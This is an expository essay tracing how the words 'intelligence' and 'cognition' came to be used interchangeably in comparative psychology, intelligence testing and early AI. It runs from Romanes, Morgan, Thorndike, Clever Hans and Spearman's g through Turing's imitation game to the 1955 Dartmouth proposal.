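# Intelligence and Cognition: How Two Undefined Words Came to Be Used Interchangeably in AI and the Study of Animals

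## Two words and the problem of defining them

Scientists use "intelligence" and "cognition" as their two general words for mental ability and mental activity. Roughly, cognition is taking in, storing and using information, and intelligence is the ability to use it well in learning, solving problems and coping with new circumstances. Psychologists apply both words to people, comparative psychologists to other animals, and computer scientists to machines. Scientists have not generally agreed on a definition of either word, and many writers use one where others would use the other.

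The journal *Animal Cognition* used both words in its first issue. *Animal cognition*, a two-page editorial by the founding editor, Tatiana Czeschlik (1998), gave the journal's subject as the evolution of "intelligence" (the quotation marks are Czeschlik's) and of "intelligent behaviour and intelligent systems from invertebrates to humans", and mentioned basic and complex cognitive abilities in the same sentence. *Animal Cognition, Past Present and Future, a 25th Anniversary Special Issue*, by two later editors, Kelly and Lea, lists the books that made the field well known in the 1980s and 1990s, including Vauclair's *L'intelligence de l'animal* of 1992, which came out in English four years later as *Animal Cognition*.

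The same thing happens in AI. *Not only a lack of right definitions* (2010), a paper on how to build cognition into machines, uses the phrase "Intelligence (cognition)" and defines both as a system's ability to process information. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo finds that animal researchers and philosophers commonly conflate intelligence with cognition and rationality, with only a few exceptions.

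### Where the words come from

"Cognition" comes from the Latin *cognoscere*, to get to know or to recognise. English writers were using it by the mid-fifteenth century to mean comprehension or the act of knowing. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), a set of short statements by eleven researchers, lists "recognise", "agnostic" and "knowledge" among the word's relatives. In the eighteenth century, Scottish and German philosophers divided the mind into feeling, will and cognition, which covered everything to do with knowing.

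"Intelligence" comes through Old French from the Latin *intelligentia*, which Wiktionary's *intelligence* entry derives from *inter*, between, and *legere*, to choose, pick out or read. The word had a grander meaning in medieval English than it does now. The first sense in the Middle English Dictionary's *intelliǧence* entry is the highest faculty of the mind, which grasps general truths. Chaucer's translation of Boethius, from around 1380, ranks the faculties from lowest to highest as the senses, imagination, reason and intelligence.

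By 1900 psychologists had reversed that order, treating intelligence as something animals plainly had and reason as something they might lack. The Encyclopædia Britannica (1911) article quotes two psychologists, Stout and Baldwin, who noticed that people spoke freely of "animal intelligence" but found "animal intellect" odd, because they tended to keep "intellect" for conceptual thought. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020), a history of the word's political uses, places "intelligence" on the margins of English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread together with eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. By then, people had come to think of mental ability as something one person has more of than another.

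That difference between the words survives. Biologists will call one crow more intelligent than another, but hardly anyone calls it more cognitive.

### The broad and the narrow sense of cognition

In its broad sense, cognition means all the ways a system takes in, stores, processes and acts on information. This is close to the definition that the biologist Sara Shettleworth gave for animals, and it includes both seeing a predator and remembering where the food was yesterday. In its narrow sense, cognition means only the demanding processes, such as reasoning, planning and using concepts.

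The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a contributor to *What is cognition?*, calls people who use the broad sense liberals and those who use the narrow sense conservatives. Heyes is a liberal and thinks most scientists are too. Heyes considers both usages legitimate, and objects only when someone demonstrates cognition in the broad sense and then claims to have shown it in the narrow sense. Heyes's example is a well-known experiment in which rooks dropped stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach. The birds were certainly handling information in an adaptive way, but Heyes thinks they were no more likely to be reasoning than a rat that presses a lever for food.

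Much of the quarrel is about associative learning, which is learning that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward. A dog that has heard a bell before every meal learns to expect food when the bell rings. A rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often. Psychologists call the first classical conditioning and the second operant conditioning, and they find both across most of the animal kingdom.

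Two contributors to the same 2019 collection disagree about whether associative learning is cognition. Nicky Clayton, who studies the minds of crows and their relatives, lists it among the non-cognitive processes that might explain a clever-looking performance. Thomas Suddendorf starts from the broad sense of "cognition" and concludes that associative learning is cognitive too. He adds that modern theories of associative learning are far from simple, because they include prediction errors (the gap between what an animal expected and what it got) and changes in what an animal has learned about a stimulus that is no longer there.

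Kelly and Lea see problems with both the broad and the narrow sense of "cognition". The broad sense counts conditioning as one of the mechanisms of cognition, so they argue that it is meaningless to ask whether a behaviour is cognitive "or just conditioning". But a word that covers even the most obvious conditioning may exclude nothing. The narrow sense limits cognition to whatever conditioning cannot explain, but a sufficiently determined theorist can always shrink that category by treating even an explicit rule in someone's head as another learned stimulus. They suggest defining the narrow sense as reflection, in which an animal reviews information that its present surroundings do not supply, as people do when they replay yesterday or imagine tomorrow. They add that their journal has always published work under both senses.

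This partly explains why the two words are used interchangeably. Coelho Mollo observes that cognition in the narrow sense largely coincides with what people mean by intelligence. A writer who uses the narrow sense therefore has little need for two words. The broad sense also covers much perception and habit that isn't intelligent, so a writer who uses it needs both.

Most cognitive scientists explain cognition in terms of internal representations. An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it, such as food or a predator, and that the system uses to guide behaviour. Because it stands for something, it can be wrong. How the brain codes a representation affects what an animal can do with it, and Richard Byrne, another contributor to the 2019 collection, uses cold as an example. An animal that represents cold only as something unpleasant can learn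 to avoid the places where it felt cold. An animal that represents cold as a point on a scale from very cold to very hot can also look for ways to move along the scale, such as huddling or exercise. Some researchers deny that cognition needs representations and tie it instead to the way living things maintain themselves.

### Behaviour, process and measurement

A behavioural definition identifies something by what a system does, regardless of what happens inside it, while a process definition identifies it by the kind of internal process that produces the behaviour. Byrne gives a process definition of cognition as the acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a well-known behavioural definition of intelligence, informally equating it with an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

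A behavioural definition is attractive because it can apply to an octopus, a person and a computer program, even though they may work in quite different ways. A definition that required one particular mechanism would decide the comparison before anyone had tested anything. Behaviour is also easier to observe than what produces it. The usual objection, which *What is AI, what is it not* (2025) brings against Legg and Hutter, is that a system might look intelligent while understanding nothing. A process definition answers that objection, but someone then has to say which process is the right one and find it in a creature that cannot describe what it is doing.

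An operational definition names a procedure for detecting or measuring something and makes no claim about its essence. Oliver Brock, a roboticist trying to clarify the vocabulary, complains in *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) that the only consensus about biological intelligence is the circular formula that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. The formula is useless as an account of what intelligence is, but tolerable as an operational definition because it specifies exactly what a psychologist should do and what number to record.

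Coelho Mollo acknowledges the limits of such a definition. A purely behavioural test will miss the intelligence of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake and thinking but almost wholly unable to move. The test detects only symptoms of intelligence, which may be missing in an intelligent being and, in unusual cases, may appear without intelligence. Coelho Mollo accepts such failures as long as the definition works for the animals and machines that researchers actually encounter.

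A definition is often both behavioural and operational, but it can be only one of these. Someone who holds that intelligence simply *is* success at reaching goals defines it by behaviour and is making a claim about its essence. An experimenter can also use behaviour as an operational test for an inner process, for instance by changing a task slightly and watching whether the animal applies the solution it already learned.

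### A dog opens a gate

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (revised 1903), the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan describes how his fox terrier Tony let himself out into the road. The dog lifted the latch of an iron gate with his head and waited for the gate to swing open. A passer-by might well have concluded that Tony understood how latches work.

But Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down beside the gate for three or four minutes, pushing his head between the railings in different places to look at the road. Once he happened to lift the latch with his head. He pulled back and was already looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate moving. From then on Morgan left the gate for Tony to open. The dog tried the wrong places less and less, but it took about a dozen outings, over nearly three weeks, before he went straight to the latch.

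Morgan considered this a typical case of intelligence, by which he meant profiting from experience. He kept the word "rational" for an animal that grasps how the means lead to the end, and he saw no sign that Tony did. Coelho Mollo's standard is more demanding, requiring behaviour that is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Tony had a goal and he learned, but his flexibility is doubtful. In a later book, *The Animal Mind*, Morgan recalls using a great many biscuits to try to make Tony lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head, without success. In another trial, Morgan threw a ball against one side of a corner, day after day, until Tony had learned a short cut to meet the rebound. On the fifth day he threw it against the other side, and Tony took the old short cut and went eleven minutes without finding the ball.

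Tony's habit was cognitive in the broad sense, since he perceived, remembered and acted on what he remembered. It probably wasn't cognitive in the narrow sense. A lucky accident followed by a reward is enough to explain a habit that developed this slowly, and Morgan saw no evidence that the dog had thought it over.

Tony therefore counts as intelligent but not cognitive under Morgan's idea of intelligence and the narrow sense of cognition. He counts as cognitive but not clearly intelligent under the broad sense of cognition and Coelho Mollo's standard for intelligence. People could give these different answers while agreeing on all the facts. But they would all need the trick's history to know what process lay behind it, since Morgan insisted that a single observation, however exact, is not enough to interpret what an animal does.

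### Three different complaints

People who grumble that nobody can define these words may mean quite different things by it.

Some people who call these words undefined mean that no definition exists, or at least none that captures what intelligence or cognition is. Legg and Hutter opened one of their papers by remarking that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and *Cognition spaces* (2026) reports that cognition also lacks a definition with broad support across disciplines. If that is the problem, solving it requires a better theory of minds.

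Others mean that there are too many definitions. Legg and Hutter themselves gathered some seventy, from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Brock finds that engineers write about computational, physical, neural, embodied, morphological and mechanical intelligence, using definitions that are inconsistent with each other. But there may still be a fair amount of agreement among the many definitions of intelligence. Coelho Mollo finds that many share the same few features, above all generality, flexibility, pursuit of goals and learning from experience. If the problem is too many definitions, the task is mostly to compare them and choose.

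The remaining complaint is that a definition fits only humans. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* includes a statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence as a general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas and learn quickly. Although the statement is definite and many experts agree on it, it gives a biologist little idea of where to start with a honeybee. Intelligence tests often rely on language and arithmetic, which excludes nearly every other species. Taking human abilities as the standard is called anthropocentrism, and neither more theory nor more agreement among people who study human intelligence would correct it.

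These complaints are easy to confuse, though a word could have either fault without the other. *What is AI, what is it not* combines them in one sentence, which questions whether AI researchers may borrow words that are rooted in human behaviour and lack accepted definitions. Correcting the human bias is also difficult. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing when comparing two AI agents as when comparing two people, since otherwise one word would name two concepts. That is reasonable, but the more closely a definition follows the word's meaning for people, the harder it becomes to remove human abilities from the measure of intelligence.

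### What depends on the choice

The choice of sense affects what scientists study. Kelly and Lea recommend the broad sense to anyone starting to study a new group of animals, because almost any finding about how those animals learn is useful at that stage. They recommend the narrow sense to anyone testing for reflection. Heyes points out that, on a strictly narrow reading, much of the work of self-described cognitive scientists, including studies of plants, shoals of fish and swarms of bees, has nothing to do with cognition.

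It also affects which systems get credit for having a mind. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, complains in the 2019 collection that some scholars define "cognition" so broadly that they can find it in plants or ant colonies, and so hint at something like thinking where the evidence shows only information processing. Chittka thinks this helps to interest the editors of prestigious journals. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky worries about the opposite bias, because people long used both words to separate humans from animals and to justify feeling superior to them. Ölveczky would seriously consider giving up the word "cognition". *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns of both mistakes with AI systems, because careless experiments can make a system look more or less capable than it is.

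The stakes have been higher with "intelligence" because the word praises as well as describes. Cave traces to Aristotle the argument that those with more reason should rule those with less, and shows how European colonial powers later used it to justify seizing other people's land.

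## Animal intelligence and mental tests, 1882 to the 1930s

"Intelligence" became a scientific word twice in about forty years, first for something animals had and then for something mental tests measured. Each time, researchers took it from ordinary speech and got useful results with it, but some of the best of them came to distrust the word.

### Romanes and the ladder of mind

The zoologist George Romanes, a friend of Darwin, wanted to write a textbook for scientists on the level of intelligence each kind of animal had reached. He first needed a way to tell whether an animal had a mind at all. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he proposed asking whether the animal learns from its own experience to do new things, or to do old things differently. If it does, he argued, its behaviour can't be wholly reflex, because heredity could not have provided in advance for changes within one animal's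 lifetime. A hungry dog that eats meat when it smells it may be acting by reflex, but a dog that has learned to wait for a spoken signal before eating gives as good evidence of mind as a person would.

Under this test, learning was evidence of a mind, but failure to learn did not rule one out, because an animal might have faint consciousness that its behaviour did not reveal.

Romanes once watched through a microscope as a rotifer, a tiny water animal, gripped a much larger one with the forceps on its tail. The larger rotifer took hold of a piece of weed and jerked from side to side for several minutes until it threw its attacker off. He thought the scene looked as intelligent as anything could. But nobody had shown that a rotifer could learn, so he kept to his rule and did not accept the fight as evidence of mind.

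He then ranked behaviour in three levels. Reflexes were at the bottom and needed no mind. Above them came instinct, which he defined as reflex action with consciousness added. In instinct, an animal does something useful without needing to learn it or know why it works, and other members of its species do it in much the same way. At the top he put "reason or intelligence", the deliberate fitting of means to ends by an animal that knows how the means lead to the ends.

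Romanes called the top level of his scale both "reason" and "intelligence" because he thought that, if an oyster profited by experience, it would be less jarring to speak of its intelligence than of its reason. But profiting by experience is different from knowing how means lead to ends, and he used "intelligence" for both. Morgan's terrier Tony learned from experience to open a gate latch but gave no sign of understanding how this opened the gate.

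Romanes's evidence was also weak. He had meant to rely only on observers of known competence, but the most remarkable stories came from unknown people. He accepted these if the observer was named and there was little room for faulty observation, and he looked for similar reports from independent observers. Those checks help guard against a lone liar or a careless witness, but not against a mistake that all dog owners are inclined to make.

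The ladder has lasted better than the anecdotes. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), Barton and Barrett find that much current research on animal minds is still based on the same scale, from simple reflexes up to flexible control of behaviour.

### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 Morgan laid down the rule now known as Morgan's Canon: nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a process lower on the scale of mental evolution could fairly explain it.

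Morgan expressly denied that the point of this rule was simplicity, though it resembles the usual advice to prefer simple explanations. He conceded that "the dog thought it out" is often the simplest explanation. A sudden crack in the earth would also be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages, but geologists reject that explanation.

His own reasons came from evolution. He compared the psychologist to a chronometer trying to understand other timepieces from knowledge of its own mechanism. It would understand other chronometers well but would do badly with a kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum instead of a spring. People are in the same position with animals, since each person directly knows only their own mind.

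Morgan considered three ways a dog's mind might differ from a man's. It might match the man's up to a certain level and then stop, it might have every human faculty on a smaller scale, or each faculty might vary separately, so that the dog surpassed the man in one and lacked another. Morgan thought the third by far the most likely, because natural selection would develop whatever helped each species in its own way of life. It was also the hardest to work with, because it gave the observer no formula for converting a human mind into a dog's. And if higher faculties evolved out of lower ones, some animals would not have reached the higher ones yet. So the observer needed evidence that an animal had a higher faculty before using that faculty to explain its behavior.

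The argument supports caution about attributing higher faculties to animals. It is less clear that it supports choosing the lower explanation over leaving the question open, and philosophers still argue about this. People often forget that Morgan added a qualification. The Canon allows an observer to explain a particular action by a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

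### Cats in boxes

Morgan had watched one dog at one gate. Edward Thorndike, a graduate student in his early twenties, built an apparatus that posed the same kind of problem. His monograph, *Animal Intelligence*, appeared in June 1898, and Clark (2019) describes its aim as tracing human mental faculties back to their origins in other animals. Thorndike used Romanes's title but dismissed his anecdotal evidence. He pointed out that dogs get lost all the time and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, whereas a dog that finds its way home across a city becomes a famous anecdote.

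Thorndike shut a hungry cat in a slatted wooden box and put food outside. The cat could open the door by pulling a loop, pressing a lever or stepping on a platform, depending on the box. At first it clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out, until it happened to open the door. Thorndike noted how long it had taken, let the cat eat, and put it back in the box.

In one of the easier boxes, where the cat had to pull a loop, his cat No. 12 took 160 seconds to get out the first time. The next three trials took 30, 90 and 60 seconds. From about the sixteenth trial it needed ten seconds or less.

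Thorndike argued that if a cat had worked out that the loop opened the door, its escape times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low. Instead the times fell gradually and unevenly. He concluded that the cats did not reason, and that the reward had gradually strengthened whichever movement came before it while the useless movements faded. Cats that had watched another cat escape did no better, which was evidence against the idea that they were learning how the box worked.

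This was a great improvement on letters from dog owners, because anyone could build the box and repeat the trials. But Beran, Parrish and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Cognition*, object that the boxes prevented the animals from learning except by trial and error. A cat can't reason about how a loop moves a bolt if it can't see how the two are connected. The slow learning curves are good evidence of how cats learned to leave Thorndike's boxes, but much weaker evidence that cats never reason.

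The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tried the opposite arrangement with chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He put everything needed for the solution in view, such as a banana hanging out of reach and a box to stand on. Some of the apes stopped, seemed to take in the situation, and solved the problem in one go. Köhler titled his 1917 book *Intelligenzprüfungen an Anthropoiden*, "intelligence tests on anthropoid apes", and used "intelligence" for exactly these solutions. Morgan had used the same word for what Tony did, and had kept "reason" for grasping how a thing works. A reader of both books who missed this difference would have thought the two men disagreed about animals.

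### The horse that answered questions

In 1904 a horse named Hans was answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music in Berlin by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and sincerely believed that the horse could think. A group of experts looked for tricks and found none. Visitors proposed that Hans was picking up whispers, smells, hypnotic suggestion or rays from the human brain.

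As a first control in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst asked the horse each kind of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. For numerals in the second condition, someone held up a card that only the horse could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

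| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Pfungst mixed the two conditions, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures. The control could still fail if someone else present knew the answer. When he asked Hans on which weekday certain dates fell, Hans got 4 out of 14 right, but the horse's keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays of those dates. Hans failed on more remote dates, whose weekdays the keeper could not work out.

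So the answers were coming from people, and Pfungst set out to find how. He put large blinders on Hans and stood beside him. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of 35 trials when he certainly could not. Earlier tests with blinders had misled people because the blinders were too small, and Hans, who struggled hard to see his questioner, could sometimes look around them.

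Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten had no idea he was doing this. Other questioners, including Pfungst, made the same movements. Observers with stopwatches timed the man and the horse separately, to check that the jerk came before the horse drew back his foot. Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number he liked by making the movements deliberately.

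Hans had learned from experience to read movements so small that people looking straight at them missed them. That is good evidence of a mind by Romanes's criterion, and it is intelligence in Morgan's sense. Yet scientists usually tell the story as a warning against crediting animals with too much, and researchers now apply it to machines as well. Pfungst disproved only the explanation that Hans understood numbers. The number of correct taps could not have settled that question, so Pfungst had to change the conditions and see how this affected the taps.

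### Why behaviourists gave up mental terms

Margaret Floy Washburn, whose textbook *The Animal Mind* appeared in 1908, responded to all this by being more careful about inferring minds. Beran and colleagues quote her argument that people infer other people's minds from behaviour, just as they infer animals' minds. The inference is weaker for animals because they behave less like the observer than other people do, but anyone who says it can never work for animals must also give up human psychology.

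In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson published the manifesto of behaviourism, the view that psychology should study only what organisms can be observed to do. He complained that animal psychologists would run a good experiment on how a rat learns a maze and then feel obliged to invent a consciousness for the rat, which added nothing to the findings. Human psychologists relied on introspection, in which trained people report on their own experience. When two laboratories got different reports, each could blame the other's observers, and no further experiment would settle the matter. Watson wanted psychology to predict and control behaviour, and he thought it could do so without words such as "consciousness" and "mind".

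Romanes had defined "intelligence" by conscious knowledge of means and ends, the kind of thing Watson wanted to get rid of. A behaviourist could still use the word to mean quick learning, but in animal laboratories the plainer word "learning" often replaced it, since anyone could count trials and errors. Not all behaviourists were as strict as Watson. Barton and Barrett point out that many behaviourist approaches did not exclude internal processes. In the 1930s, for example, Edward Tolman wrote about the purposes and expectations of rats, but he tied each of them to something the rat did.

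### Spearman's general factor

Meanwhile psychologists who studied people had begun to put intelligence into numbers. They did so with correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together: 1 means perfectly, and 0 means that a person's score on one gives no clue to their score on the other. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's standing in different subjects and on simple tests of the senses. The correlations were positive throughout. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Here are four of the subjects he studied at a preparatory school:

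| | Classics | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |

The correlations fall from left to right in each row and from top to bottom in each column. Classics correlates most strongly with the other subjects, and music least. Spearman explained this order by supposing that every subject draws on one general factor, which he later called *g*, and on an ability specific to that subject.

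A subject's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. If that is right, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlations of classics with French and English, then dividing by the correlation between French and English, gives 0.83 × 0.78 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.97. The French and English loadings cancel out, leaving the square of the classics loading, so the loading itself is about 0.98. Dividing the other numbers in the classics row by 0.98 gives loadings of 0.85 for French, 0.80 for English and 0.64 for music.

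The calculation did not use two of the correlations in the table, so they provide a check on it. The correlation between French and music should be 0.85 × 0.64, or 0.54, and the actual figure is 0.57. The correlation between English and music should be 0.80 × 0.64, or 0.51, which matches the actual figure. One number per subject reproduces the whole table quite well.

Spearman reasoned correctly that a general factor, *g*, would produce this pattern, but he then inferred the factor from the pattern. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to construct artificial scores from many small independent elements. Each "test" used a different but overlapping handful of them, and the correlations showed the same sort of pattern even though he had included no general factor. The factor summarizes the correlations well, but several different mechanisms could produce them, so the pattern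 does not prove that *g* is a single thing in the head.

*g* also depends on differences between people. If everyone had the same ability in each subject, there would be no correlations, and so no *g*, however clever they were.

### Fourteen psychologists and then two dozen more

Intelligence tests became a large business after the US Army used them on recruits in the First World War. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they thought intelligence was and how best to measure it. The fourteen who replied did not agree. Lewis Terman, who had produced the best-known American test, defined intelligence as the ability to think in abstract terms. Thorndike, by then an educational psychologist, defined it as the power to give good responses from the point of view of truth. Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations in life,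 and Walter Dearborn as the capacity to learn or profit by experience.

These definitions differ greatly in which animals count as intelligent. Tony was intelligent by Dearborn's definition, which is almost the same as Morgan's, but probably no dog has ever been intelligent by Terman's. The difference hardly mattered to the two men in practice, because both were discussing the same sort of test for the same sort of schoolchild.

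In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman described "intelligence" as "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none". He offered *g* as something a psychologist could calculate.

In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise with about two dozen experts. Sternberg and Cynthia Berg then counted how often each feature of intelligence came up in the two symposia, and found a moderate correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of frequencies. Adaptation to the environment and higher-level thinking, such as reasoning and problem solving, were prominent both times. The main addition in 1986 was metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own cognition, which had hardly appeared in 1921. The experts still had not agreed on a definition, but they had begun to explain intelligence in the vocabulary of cognition.

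### Boring's way out

Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist, thought the argument over intelligence should have started from what testers had observed. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) reports that people differ widely in their scores and can't change them much by trying, and that someone who does well on one test usually does well on another. Children's scores rise until some time in their teens, while their rank among other children stays about the same. Boring concluded that psychologists who want to measure intelligence have to begin by defining it as whatever ability makes people score well on the tests.

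Boring called this a narrow definition and offered it as a starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He would have preferred a technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader, but he thought it was too late to change. Later writers often quote the definition as if it were a cynical joke or a complete theory.

He also noticed a confusion much like the one between intelligence and cognition. Testers called a score a "mental age" and the rise in scores "mental growth", which treated intelligence as the whole mind, and so the army results caused alarm that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen. Boring answered that only tested intelligence stops growing in adolescence, while knowledge and skill presumably keep growing through adult life; the army had competent surgeons with low scores.

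The definition has advantages as long as everyone tested belongs to one population, with a shared language and similar schooling. Two psychologists who disagree about the nature of intelligence can give the same test and get about the same scores. They can then find out whether the scores predict success in an occupation, or whether children's scores resemble their parents'. Boring used the definition this way when he said that nobody could yet say with assurance whether intelligence was inherited, because the necessary correlations between parents and children were not available.

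Defining intelligence as what the tests measure leaves open which tests count. Labeling a spelling test an intelligence test doesn't make it one, so whoever chooses the tests must already have an idea of intelligence. Boring's partial answer was that good tests correlate with each other, and that the common factor is what they measure. That works once there is an accepted set of tests to compare a new one with.

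It is also why the definition can't be carried over to other species. The journalist Walter Lippmann had made a related point a few months earlier in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), where he contrasted the tests with a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length, so the same rule can measure soldiers or a heap of bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in that way.

To show that a pigeon's speed in learning to peck the right panel measures intelligence in Boring's sense, a psychologist would have to show that it correlates with scores on intelligence tests, and pigeons have no such scores. Boring himself wrote that a maze or a puzzle box measures some special ability along with the common factor, and can't count as a test of intelligence until someone establishes the correlation. A psychologist could test many pigeons on many tasks and look for a common factor, as researchers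 later did with several species. But that factor would describe how pigeons differ from one another. The analysis wouldn't show whether it was the same as the human factor, or how much of it a pigeon had compared with a person.

The pigeon therefore has no score, rather than a score of zero, just as a person has no score on a test in a language they have never learned.

A machine of the 1920s was in much the same position, even if it could attempt part of the test. An adding machine could have done the sums in an army test faster than any recruit. But a recruit's good arithmetic is a sign that he will do well on other tasks, because these abilities go together in people, while an adding machine's shows only that it can add. The meaning of the score depends on correlations that psychologists found in people, and they would have to look for them again in any new kind of test-taker.

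### One maze for everybody

An obvious remedy is to invent a test that every species can take. Harold Fink tried this in a 1954 study, which Thomas (1986) admires but criticizes in detail in *Vertebrate Intelligence*. Fink built a maze with four alleys and taught his subjects to find a reward at the end of each in turn. He tested dogs, cats, pigs, chickens, rats, a goat, a rabbit, 45 turtles and tortoises, and 50 college students, who wore blindfolds and traced a version of the maze with a finger.

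Fink worked hard to make the test fair to each species. Because turtles are slow, he gave them thirty minutes for a trial and dogs little more than a minute. But animals learn to connect two events more easily when the events are close together, so a dog that reached its food quickly still had an advantage. He gave the animals their whole daily ration as rewards in the maze, which suits dogs less well than rats, because rats naturally eat little and often. He had no way to make the foods equally attractive, and he didn't try to correct for differences in eyesight or smell.

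People ranked first in the maze, and the eastern painted turtle ranked ahead of the goat, the rat, the rabbit and the cat. Thomas does not conclude that turtles are cleverer than cats, since every species eventually learned the maze and the order might reflect intelligence, senses, appetite or age.

Thomas thinks it better to ask whether an animal can learn a task at all, under conditions that suit it, than to compare how fast different species learn. This avoids some of Fink's problems, but drawing conclusions from negative results is still risky. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman rewarded animals for choosing one of two panels and repeatedly switched which panel was rewarded. Monkeys, rats and pigeons got quicker at adjusting to each switch, whether they had to go by the position of the panel or by what was on it. Turtles improved only when they had to go by position, and fish did not improve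 on either version. By 1975 other experiments had overturned this apparent ranking of vertebrates by finding some improvement in reptiles and fish on both versions.

Thomas, writing in the same year as the second symposium, calls intelligence "a fictitious entity" with no standard definition. He also considers the view that each species is intelligent in its own way and that comparison is pointless. He says anyone who fully accepts this view may as well admit that a cockroach is as intelligent as a human. In his review he treats intelligence as learning ability, because that is the part he thinks psychologists can measure and compare. Romanes had used much the same test a century earlier to decide whether an animal had a mind.

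## Artificial intelligence and the cognitive revolution, 1950 to 1981

An adding machine of the 1920s could do only the sums in an intelligence test. By 1950 a few laboratories had electronic computers that could carry out any calculation for which someone could write the instructions, and people began to ask whether such a machine could think. Over the next thirty years, computer scientists called what they hoped to give machines "intelligence", while psychologists called what they studied in people "cognition". Some of the most influential researchers used the same programs both to pursue machine intelligence and to study human cognition.

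### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing had worked out much of the theory of computing in the 1930s. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. He saw no point in starting from a definition of "think", arguing that anyone who looked for the word's meaning in its common use would end up settling the question by opinion poll, which he called absurd.

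In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's part and, in Turing's later wording, a man takes the woman's. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, points out that the standard for the machine is therefore how often the interrogator is wrong in the game between the man and the woman.

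Because the players type, a machine is not disadvantaged by having no face or voice, and the interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In one of Turing's invented examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player replies that it never could write poetry. In another, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764. An instant correct answer would have revealed a computer, but the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

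A machine can fail Turing's imitation game by being too good at something. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection a very strong one. The objection does not matter, however, for a machine that plays well. Success in the game is evidence of thinking, but failure is very little evidence of its absence. Romanes's learning test for animals worked the same way, though many species can pass it and humans are the only species that can pass Turing's.

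Copeland insists that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. If thinking were defined as success in the imitation game, nothing that failed the game could think, but Turing allowed that a thinking thing might fail. In a 1952 discussion, he said that he was not trying to define thinking. The game is an operational test based on behaviour, and it leaves open what thinking is.

Turing put "intelligence" in the title of his paper but asked whether machines can think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds "intelligence" or "intelligent" in only two other places in the paper, and infers that Turing took thinking and intelligence to be more or less the same thing. Turing also predicted that ordinary usage would change, so that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

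### Intelligent if a human did it

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application that four researchers sent to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. They asked for $13,500 so that ten men could spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), as the application was titled, started from the conjecture that someone could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

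John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon edited a book, *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy was disappointed that few of its papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently. Half a century later, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he and his colleagues chose the new term "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast".

The body of the proposal contains no definition of intelligence. The sentence people quote as its definition comes from a mailing list at the end of some copies. The list describes the problem as making a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It includes people who had taken part in the workshop, so it must date from after the summer of 1956.

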